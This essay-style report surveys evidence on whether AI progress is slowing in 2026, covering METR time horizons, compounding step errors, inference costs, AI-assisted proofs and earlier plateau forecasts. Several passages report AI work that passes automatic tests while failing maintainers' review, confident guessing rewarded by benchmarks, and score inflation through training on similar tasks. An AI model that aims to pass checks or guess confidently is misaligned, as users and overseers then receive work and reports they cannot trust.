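Epoch AI designed this test to detect acceleration, and most of the curves it tried could not show a slowdown. The two lines that predicted best could have shown one if the line for reasoning models had been flatter than the other, but it was steeper.

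### Has progress doubled again?

METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on unusual access to the company's internal data between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate, which uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. On that index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

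*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. But when it included models from other developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation, that Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI help had doubled the pace a second time, the best models should be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once.

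This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, because the earlier period already contains OpenAI's faster progress. It fits less easily with Anthropic's release of a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, because Anthropic would then have had to take many more months to get the full benefit of reasoning. METR also saw evidence that outsiders can't check, so nostalgebraist's account is plausible but not clearly better.

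Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out. People disagree about how large the acceleration is and what caused it, but none of these readings implies a slowdown. Even METR's lowest estimate of 1.1 is slightly faster than before.

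### How small gains in accuracy add up

METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch between loss and capability depends on how well models use long answers, and long tasks are also where tiny improvements in accuracy matter most. Sinha and colleagues make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). As in the Tower of Hanoi, one wrong step spoils the result, so a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ if its mistakes are independent. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps it completes half the time:

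n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Gain from the row above | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 | 2,231 |

A benchmark made of single steps would show a plateau after the second row, even though the length of task the model could finish kept growing tenfold with each row. In practice, halving the error rate per step doubles that length. If the number of steps in a task is proportional to the time a person needs to do it, METR's tenfold yearly increase in task length requires the error rate per step to fall to a tenth of its previous value each year.

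The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, and the true horizon could be shorter or longer than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Models made more mistakes once their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, though reasoning largely removed it. Errors that lead to more errors shorten the horizon. But a model that runs its code and fixes failures can finish a task despite many wrong steps.

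METR's data give another reason not to take the formula literally. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon on the older set of tasks, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt were like a coin toss, six successes or six failures in a row would happen on only about 3% of the tasks. Most failures must therefore have been due to something about the particular task, such as a need for a method the model didn't know or a difficulty it couldn't get past. Some of these tasks may have had many more steps than others. Still, the pattern looks more like missing knowledge or skills than random mistakes, and developers may have raised the horizon as much by filling those gaps as by making models more careful.

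### A scale without a natural unit

Equal steps on these scales need not be equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose more or less as METR assumes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

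This casts some doubt on the acceleration of 2024. Between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best horizons rose from 5 or 6 minutes to an hour, and most of that rise was through the easy stretch, where a steady increase in ability would have looked like a sudden burst. The objection doesn't apply to the rise from 60 to 320 minutes between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. That took nine months, a doubling about every 3.7 months, which is close to METR's latest figure and still nearly twice as fast as the original trend.

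Uncertainty about the human times affects the trend much less than it affects the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the failed human attempts that METR leaves out and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, correcting them raises every model's horizon by that factor and leaves the slope unchanged. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

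The ECI has a similar problem, because the shape of its formula determines its unit. A different formula could make a straight trend curve gently upward or downward. Claims such as "progress is twice as fast" therefore depend on the scale, but a complete stop would show as a flat line on any scale that ranks the models correctly.

### Running out of difficult tasks

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the current rate.

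*Time Horizon 1.1* had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes the original set, which had just 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models of late 2025, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. It adds that developers train on the same kinds of task. A company that wanted a high score could collect more machine learning and security problems and fine-tune its model on them.

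Having too few difficult tasks mainly makes the newest models hard to tell apart, so it is more likely to hide progress than to exaggerate it. Training on similar tasks tends to exaggerate progress. METR's new tasks make up some of the shortage, but the longest ones rely on estimates of how long people would take. The claim that GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work is therefore much less precise than the claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do an hour's.

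### Work that a program can't check

Epoch AI found acceleration mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that require judgment. They asked models to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

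Even in programming, AI work that passes a benchmark's tests may not be good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software repairs. METR reported in a March 2026 entry in its *Notes* that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The rejected repairs presumably had faults that the tests didn't cover.

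*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that people extrapolate from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A large gap is not surprising, because the projections are for tidy tasks and the internal data are from messy real work. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that the horizon for real work lagged the projection by about a year and a half.

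But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but they are better evidence about usefulness than another high benchmark score. They suggest that progress on checkable tasks overstates progress in ordinary research. METR's earlier work is somewhat more encouraging, since it found similar exponential growth in several other domains, though the horizons differed greatly.

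### Paying for longer answers

Every extra token a reasoning model writes before answering costs money. Toby Ord has argued that the cost of running AI agents is also rising exponentially, and that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as people. If most recent progress came from spending more on each task, the trend would have to slow once the cost became too high.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes this. Redwood, a non-profit that works on AI safety, grants that costs per task have gone up, but replies that the tasks have become longer and that a person also costs more for a week of work than for an afternoon. A commenter on the essay suggested checking whether costs double faster than the time horizon does.

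Suppose a person earns $100 an hour and a model does a five-hour task for $25, or 5% of the person's pay. If the model's cost doubles each time its horizon doubles, a 40-hour task will cost $200, which is still 5%. If its cost quadruples instead, the same task will cost $1,600, or 40%, and after two more doublings of the horizon the model will cost more than the person. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the model would reach that point about a year and a half after its horizon was five hours.

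Redwood's reply is convincing about how to measure the cost. A graph of rising bills therefore isn't enough to show that progress is unsustainable. Even if costs rose faster than time horizons for a while, the result might be a delay more than a permanent limit, because developers can usually make a given level of ability much cheaper after they first reach it. Few people would be able to afford a week's work from today's best model at first, but more would later.

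### What a plateau would look like

A return to the old seven-month doubling time would be a serious slowdown, but the horizon would still more than triple every year. A plateau on this measure would require something like a year in which no new model clearly beat the best existing one, while many of the tasks remained unsolved. On the ECI, a plateau would mean a gain of only a few points in a year instead of about 17.

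No broad capability measure showed a plateau by December 2026. METR's latest doubling time for task length, 3.6 months, is longer than the 89 days it reported in January, but the two figures cover different tasks and periods, and both imply very fast growth. The ECI was still rising, and scores on WeirdML, the exception in Epoch AI's study, had been improving at a constant rate.

Nobody has a comparable record for work that depends on judgment. METR found that none of the AI-designed tests was useful, but this is a single measurement with no earlier scores for comparison. It can't show whether models are stuck or improving, because a model that is nearly good enough gets the same score as one that is far from good enough. Ho and colleagues distrust any benchmark at 0% for the same reason.

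## New discoveries and everyday failures

A model may have seen something similar to a test question, even if researchers have carefully altered it. Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty because nobody has written down an answer for the model to memorise. Generations of specialists have also failed to solve many famous problems, so solving them may require combining ideas from fields that few people know equally well. If LLMs hold their knowledge in separate pieces, combining ideas in this way should be one of the hardest tasks for them.

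### The missing discoveries

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models with "basically every known fact about the world memorized" had not, as far as he knew, made a single discovery. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes the question as typical of its time. A person who knew even a fraction as much would surely sometimes notice that a fact from one subject solves a problem in another. Wentworth's image of a bag of map pieces would explain why models did not make such connections.

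Some problems on lists of open problems have already been solved. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. This was a useful literature search, but the model hadn't solved the problems itself. Even a new proof may use techniques that the model memorised, though it can't have memorised how they fit together.

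### Solved problems in 2026

Patel's challenge was out of date within about a year. The best-known results came in six months:

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture | OpenAI's model |
| July | Jacobian conjecture, false in three or more dimensions | Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable |
| September | Navier-Stokes problem | OpenAI's model |
| October | 372 problems across mathematics, some only in part | OpenAI's model |
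| November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge and Claude |
| November | Exponent of matrix multiplication | OpenAI's model |

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which starts as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers for which the sum has no value. According to the hypothesis, every s that makes the function zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of ½. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread.

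In August 2026, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof of the hypothesis. The attempt failed, but Anthropic says it led to a new result on a related question. In *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Scientific American judged the hypothesis itself no closer to a solution. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November.

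Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. Alpöge had seen two very different ideas work together in a simpler setting, and looked for a place where the same combination might prove the hypothesis. A known proof of a similar statement, about functions instead of whole numbers, depends on making an expression equal zero many times over at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The simpler setting led them to try imitating this repetition with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge has said that Claude did far more than he did in the final stretch, which used mathematics he had not mastered.

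The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that people had already written in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted, and several independent programs accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a much shorter version from 25 November, by Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic with Claude. This version has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000.

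In a broader release in October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems given to the model at 4,000. The model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. It fully solved 63% of those 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

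The matrix multiplication result settles how fast the number of operations grows as the matrices get larger. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ operations. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the best proven exponent only from 2.3755 to 2.371339. As Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 2.25 in October, and in November it proved that no method can do better. The October improvement was about 29 times as large as all the progress from 1990 to 2024. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that only repeated expert opinion would have been wrong.

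### Has discovery sped up overall?

A few spectacular proofs don't necessarily mean that people are making discoveries faster. METR checked public records of discoveries for a change of pace, treating January 2026 as the likely turning point. AI agents gathered the data, and METR warns that it probably still contains some mistakes.

| Record | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
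| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws reported in Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics preprints per month | 368 on average | 743 in July |

The rise was steepest for security flaws, but the danger did not necessarily rise as much as the number of reports. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported flaws grew by 45%, while the number known to have been used in attacks grew by 10%. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

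METR found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, but the change was hard to measure. More preprints do not necessarily mean more mathematics. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers did not seem to contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. METR also checked well-known lists of open problems, and AI had helped to solve only three of the listed problems by August.

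METR tracked seven optimisation records, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of the chess engine Stockfish, and the exponent of matrix multiplication. AI had set a few records, but none of the seven trends had clearly accelerated. METR found this puzzling because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January that a simple model, using very little computation, improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried.

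The study appeared before the autumn results, and two of its entries were soon out of date. METR listed the matrix exponent as showing no acceleration, and OpenAI's new method came two months later. METR also listed six of the seven Millennium Prize problems as open. Mathematicians had solved one in 26 years, and AI helped to solve two more, Navier-Stokes and Riemann, within three months of the study. Mathematics has clearly sped up since August, but the other optimisation records may still be flat.

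### Does a long proof require a unified picture?

Such proofs raise the philosophical question of what kind of knowledge could produce them. One view is that an argument with thousands of connected steps would fail without a single consistent picture behind it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that solving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take a new kind of mathematics or a new link between unconnected fields (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The chain of theta lifts looks like such a link.

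The opposing view is that a system can join fragments by trying many combinations and letting a computer discard the ones that fail. Lean makes this very effective. Suppose a proof has k steps and a model gets each step right with probability q. On average, the number of attempts needed is:

checking only the finished proof: 1/qᵏ

checking each step before moving on: k/q

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right. The model needs 10,000 attempts on average if every step is checked, but 10¹⁰⁰⁰ if only the finished proof is checked. With every step checked, a model that often contradicts itself can therefore produce a consistent proof. Lean would reject the proofs Wentworth complained about, in which a symbol changes its meaning halfway through, so the consistency of a Lean proof is poor evidence that the model's own understanding is consistent.

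But the calculation assumes that someone has already divided the proof into the right steps. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads anywhere useful. A unified picture would help most in choosing the steps, so the debate depends on who made the plan and how much trial and error it took.

For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge supplied much of the plan by choosing the setting and the analogy. OpenAI's release is better evidence about planning by a model alone. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. They note that this rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents OpenAI had used before.

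Twenty million tokens is enough to explore many dead ends, but not enough for blind search. Ten plausible choices at each of 20 steps would give 10²⁰ possible routes. The model must have been good at choosing which routes to try. That ability could come from a coherent picture of the field, or from many local rules of thumb like those in Othello-GPT.

Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so formal checking doesn't obviously explain the rest. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) objects that OpenAI disclosed too little to tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly with Lean's help. He concludes that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data. His complaint is fair, because the published proofs would look nearly the same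 in either case.

Counterexamples fit the search view best. Alpöge and Claude needed to find only one set of polynomials to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, considers this much less of an achievement than a proof would have been. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that anyone could check the answer but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". But only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement.

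The length of the first Riemann proof also suggests stitching more than insight. Even the readable edition of the later version is only about 1/57 as long. An unpublished version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem started by observing that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½. This resembles GPT-5.5's bloated list of axioms. But people's first proofs are often clumsy too, and Claude helped write the short version five days later, so the first proof's length doesn't show the limit of what the model could do.

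Mathematicians may be able to judge better once they understand the ideas. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the October papers contain clever new ideas that people have yet to absorb. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with three AI systems, was 265 pages in late November and still relied on 13 statements it did not prove.

The results refute the claim that LLMs can't combine what they know into something new. They are much weaker evidence that LLMs have a unified mental model, since that would also require an LLM's separate answers to be consistent. A more direct test would be to remove the LLM's access to Lean, ask it many differently worded questions about its own proof, and check whether its answers are consistent.

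### What jagged intelligence means

People who can do advanced mathematics can usually do simple arithmetic and follow a recipe. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, uses its title phrase to describe AI systems that lack this pattern and may excel at one problem but fail at a similar one. The essay quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Williams suggests that models might solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

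Chess is a familiar example. In June 2025 the engineer Robert Caruso had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, play against a chess program for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. ChatGPT lost on the easiest level, confusing rooks with bishops and repeatedly losing track of the pieces. In a tournament on the website Kaggle that August, eight leading models played without outside chess software. Kimi K2 lost all four of its games against o3 because it couldn't produce a legal move within the attempts allowed. In the final, o3 beat Grok 4 by 4–0, and Grok repeatedly lost its queen.

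Any of these models could have explained how a bishop moves. Like the small chess models, whose moves were 99% legal but which were never entirely sound, they were better at knowing the rules than at keeping track of the board. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200, roughly that of a keen amateur. Play at that level is fairly coherent, so even in 2025 the failure varied widely between models.

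Models also give false answers with great confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues blame tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. A student who guesses on such a test will do better on average than one who leaves blanks. They compared two OpenAI models on short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
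| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank o4-mini slightly higher. But when GPT-5-thinking-mini gave an answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. The two models had about the same knowledge, but GPT-5-thinking-mini was much better at identifying questions it couldn't answer correctly. Both are small models and the questions were chosen to be difficult, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

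Mistakes also add up over long tasks. *Current Limitations of LLMs*, an essay from July 2026, reports that Claude Mythos succeeded on 99% of tasks that take a person four minutes, 80% of those that take about three hours and half of those that take about 17 hours. A company can review a model's work partway through, but the review takes up some of the time the model saved. The essay suggests having a model check itself. If it makes a mistake 10% of the time and catches 90% of its mistakes, a mistake gets through only 1% of the time. But models often accept their own errors, so a second pass by the same model probably catches fewer than 90%.

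Models sometimes seem to lose direction gradually rather than miss a single step. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices over many months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, then spiralled into irrelevant activity and rarely recovered. Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones can keep to a goal for longer. A commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* had seen Claude Fable take not much longer than an average player to finish the video game Pokémon Red.

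### Why models don't learn on the job

A new employee who is corrected gradually stops making the same mistakes. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. It can use a correction while the correction remains in its context, the text it can currently read, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Training the model on each correction would change its weights, but training on new material can damage older skills. The ability to keep learning without this damage is called continual learning.

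In a June 2025 essay, Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each plays once, makes mistakes and leaves, and the next has to learn from written notes on those mistakes. Nobody would learn to play well that way. Patel thought this was why models that could write a good paragraph were so hard to use as employees.

Developers have tried to compensate with longer contexts, summaries and files of notes. *Current Limitations of LLMs* explains that a model may still fail to combine several facts scattered through a long context. A summary may omit a detail that matters later, or preserve an early assumption that the model then has trouble revising, even when new evidence contradicts it. Good notes also work better for facts than for skills, as Patel's example of the saxophone students illustrates.

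### Three explanations of the unevenness

The unevenness may come from training, because models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. This would explain why an AI can prove a theorem while software maintainers reject about half of its repairs that pass the tests. Training also accounts for many confident false answers, which became far rarer in the newer model even though it had no more knowledge than the older one.

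But you can't predict how well models do a task just from whether a program can check it. A program can check every move in chess, and METR's optimisation records are just as easy to score. Performance seems to depend on where developers have spent their effort. METR similarly suggests that the number of security flaws found may have risen so sharply because people spent a lot of money looking for them.

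In a comment on *Current Limitations of LLMs*, one reader described models' skills as tiny islands in an ocean of human tasks. The commenter argued that when a benchmark attracts the labs' attention, it becomes another island, but models don't become more capable elsewhere. The essay's author replied that models learn whole categories, not single tests, and that there may be only a few dozen categories. In July the essay cited ARC-AGI-3 as one of the biggest gaps, but GPT-6 Astra closed much of it within about two months. Labs can evidently close a gap quickly when they work on it, but this doesn't show how much the same work improved anything else.

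The lack of lasting memory explains a different group of failures. On ARC-AGI-3, letting Astra keep its earlier reasoning was enough to bring its score close to the maximum, which is strong evidence that poor memory can hide abilities a model already has. But poor memory can't explain a false answer to a one-line question. It doesn't fully explain drift either, because Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between a model's breakdowns and the moment its context filled up, and a model can drift even with all the relevant information in its context.

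The idea that LLMs' knowledge is fragmented best explains why a model can state a rule and still break it, as in chess. But it also predicts that LLMs should do worst at problems that require ideas from distant fields, and the proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that. Defenders of the idea can reply that models connect the fragments by reasoning at length and checking the result. If so, failures should be concentrated where a model answers quickly or has nothing to check its answer against. That pattern would be weak evidence for fragmented knowledge, though, because training on tasks with checkable answers should produce almost the same one.

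An experiment could separate fragmented knowledge from missing skill by giving a model a way to check its work on a kind of task it had not trained for. Checking should help a lot if the model already had the pieces, but little if it lacked the skill. Zeng and colleagues came close to this when they had GPT-5.6 check its guesses about ARC-AGI-3 games by writing programs. Its score rose a lot, which favours fragmented knowledge. But developers train models to write and test programs, and the games gave clear feedback at every move. Planning a wedding would be a harder case, because the couple find out only on the day whether the plan worked.

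## Expert forecasts of a plateau

Prominent people have announced or predicted a plateau in AI every year since 2022, often citing everyday failures like those above. Most of these forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened. A fair check requires using the forecaster's own words, identifying which measure was supposed to flatten, and applying the same standard to forecasts of rapid progress.

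### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus published the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, when GPT-3 was the best-known LLM. The text was more cautious than the title. Marcus wrote that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks such as LLMs, "may" already be running into limits and was "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. He cited research on models larger than GPT-3, in which scale improved fluency more than truthfulness, reasoning or common sense. GPT-3 itself had written "You are now dead" as the continuation of a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it.

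Marcus accepted that larger models predicted words better, but he predicted a plateau in reasoning and reliability. He was wrong about reasoning, which improved with GPT-4 a year later and improved much further with reasoning models. He was closer to right about reliability, since in 2025 o4-mini still gave false answers to three quarters of a set of difficult questions. "Diminishing returns" was also true in the sense that each further reduction in loss took more compute than the last, but this was not a new prediction, because the scaling laws of 2020 already implied it.

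He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Nothing has refuted that claim about the limit of scaling, but it is narrower than what he wrote in 2022. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he said he would raise the same concerns again.

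Marcus's proposed remedy has held up better than his forecast. He wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, which applies explicit rules to symbols, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. His best example was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. A rule-based program beat the best neural networks 3 to 1. Several of the best results of 2026 are hybrid in this sense, such as the Riemann proof in Lean and the programs GPT-6 Astra wrote to predict ARC-AGI-3 games. But LLMs wrote much of the symbolic part themselves, which is closer to what advocates of scaling expected.

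In 2023, Bill Gates told the newspaper Handelsblatt that scalable AI had "reached a plateau", according to Futurism's *Long Way to The Top*. He seemed right for a while, since GPT-4o's time horizon was hardly longer than GPT-4's, but reasoning models then raised capability quickly.

### The AAAI survey of researchers

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of AI that included a survey of 475 people. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI.

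The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If between 31% and 55% answered the AGI question, the majority was roughly 110 to 200 people, who were probably more interested in AGI than the other respondents.

News reports also changed the survey's wording. Futurism wrote that researchers considered AGI a "very unlikely" outcome, leaving out the milder answer, "unlikely". Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* said the survey asked whether neural networks alone would be enough. The Decoder's headline mentions language models, but the survey asked about "current AI approaches", which include other methods.

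The survey was about whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A respondent could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected ten years of rapid progress, so the acceleration since then doesn't refute the majority. Even if AGI arrives, it may not be clear who was right. AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models appeared, and some respondents may not have counted the large-scale reinforcement learning used to train them as a current approach. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms. If those gains eventually led to AGI, the majority could still say that scaling had not produced it.

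The survey's result on symbolic techniques also looks weaker now. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. In October 2026, OpenAI's model proved hundreds of new results, and fewer than half of them came with a complete formal proof.

### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Within days, critics drew different conclusions from it. *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a New Yorker article by the computer scientist Cal Newport, described it as the latest product to suggest that progress on LLMs had stalled. In a radio interview published by NSPR (2025), Newport said that training bigger models for longer had "stopped working across the board". In the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, Michael Rovatsos wrote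 that the inclusion of a router, which sets how much effort to spend on each question, might be an admission that LLMs could not get much closer to AGI.

Some of GPT-5's scores were disappointing. *GPT-5* puts the model's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, at 42%, slightly below the 44% of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored 9.9%, against 16% for Grok 4, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. In *GPT-5 hot take*, Marcus wrote that the model was not the huge leap people had expected. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "phenomenal", and Understanding AI, which quotes both of them, judged it a solid model that performed at least as well as any other available.

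Much of the disagreement about GPT-5 came from people comparing it with different models. It scored only 3 points higher on the ECI than o3, which OpenAI had released in April. That is a pace of about 10 points a year, well below the usual 17, though a difference this small is hard to measure reliably. For someone who had last used GPT-4o, the gain was more than 20 points. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5*, considered the improvement from April 2024 to April 2025 larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. So users had already received most of the improvement they expected from GPT-5 in models released under other names.

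The launch also went badly for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the automatic switch between models had broken for part of the first day, so that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Some users were also upset at losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI agreed to let paying customers keep it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* treats the episode largely as a lesson about how attached people had become to a product.

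The claim that progress had stalled was wrong within months, as the longest time horizons and scores on ARC-AGI-2 both rose steeply. Newport's claim about training was partly right, because most of OpenAI's models since GPT-4 had gained little from pretraining. But "across the board" went too far, because GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's models were exceptions, and the loss on OpenAI's own models began to fall quickly in early 2026. Rovatsos's suggestion about the ceiling remains open.

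### The AI100 report of November 2026

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, appeared under a headline about scaling "running out of road". The panel's own first conclusion is that scaling faces shortages of data and computing power, which are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and more computation per answer (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Its twelfth conclusion is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it lasts, the next five should be just as surprising.

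The panel therefore described a limit on one source of progress and did not predict that progress would stop. It expected further progress to come instead from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning. Kaplan's account of how Anthropic trained its 2026 models partly supports this. However, the shift away from pretraining fits 2024 and 2025 better than 2026, when OpenAI's loss on code fell much faster. A few weeks of evidence can't settle a five-year forecast, and the panel warned that its report would be out of date before anyone read it.

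The panel found, however, that AI's economic effects did not yet show up in national statistics or companies' returns. Models can become far more capable and still change little in a business that has not reorganised its work around them.

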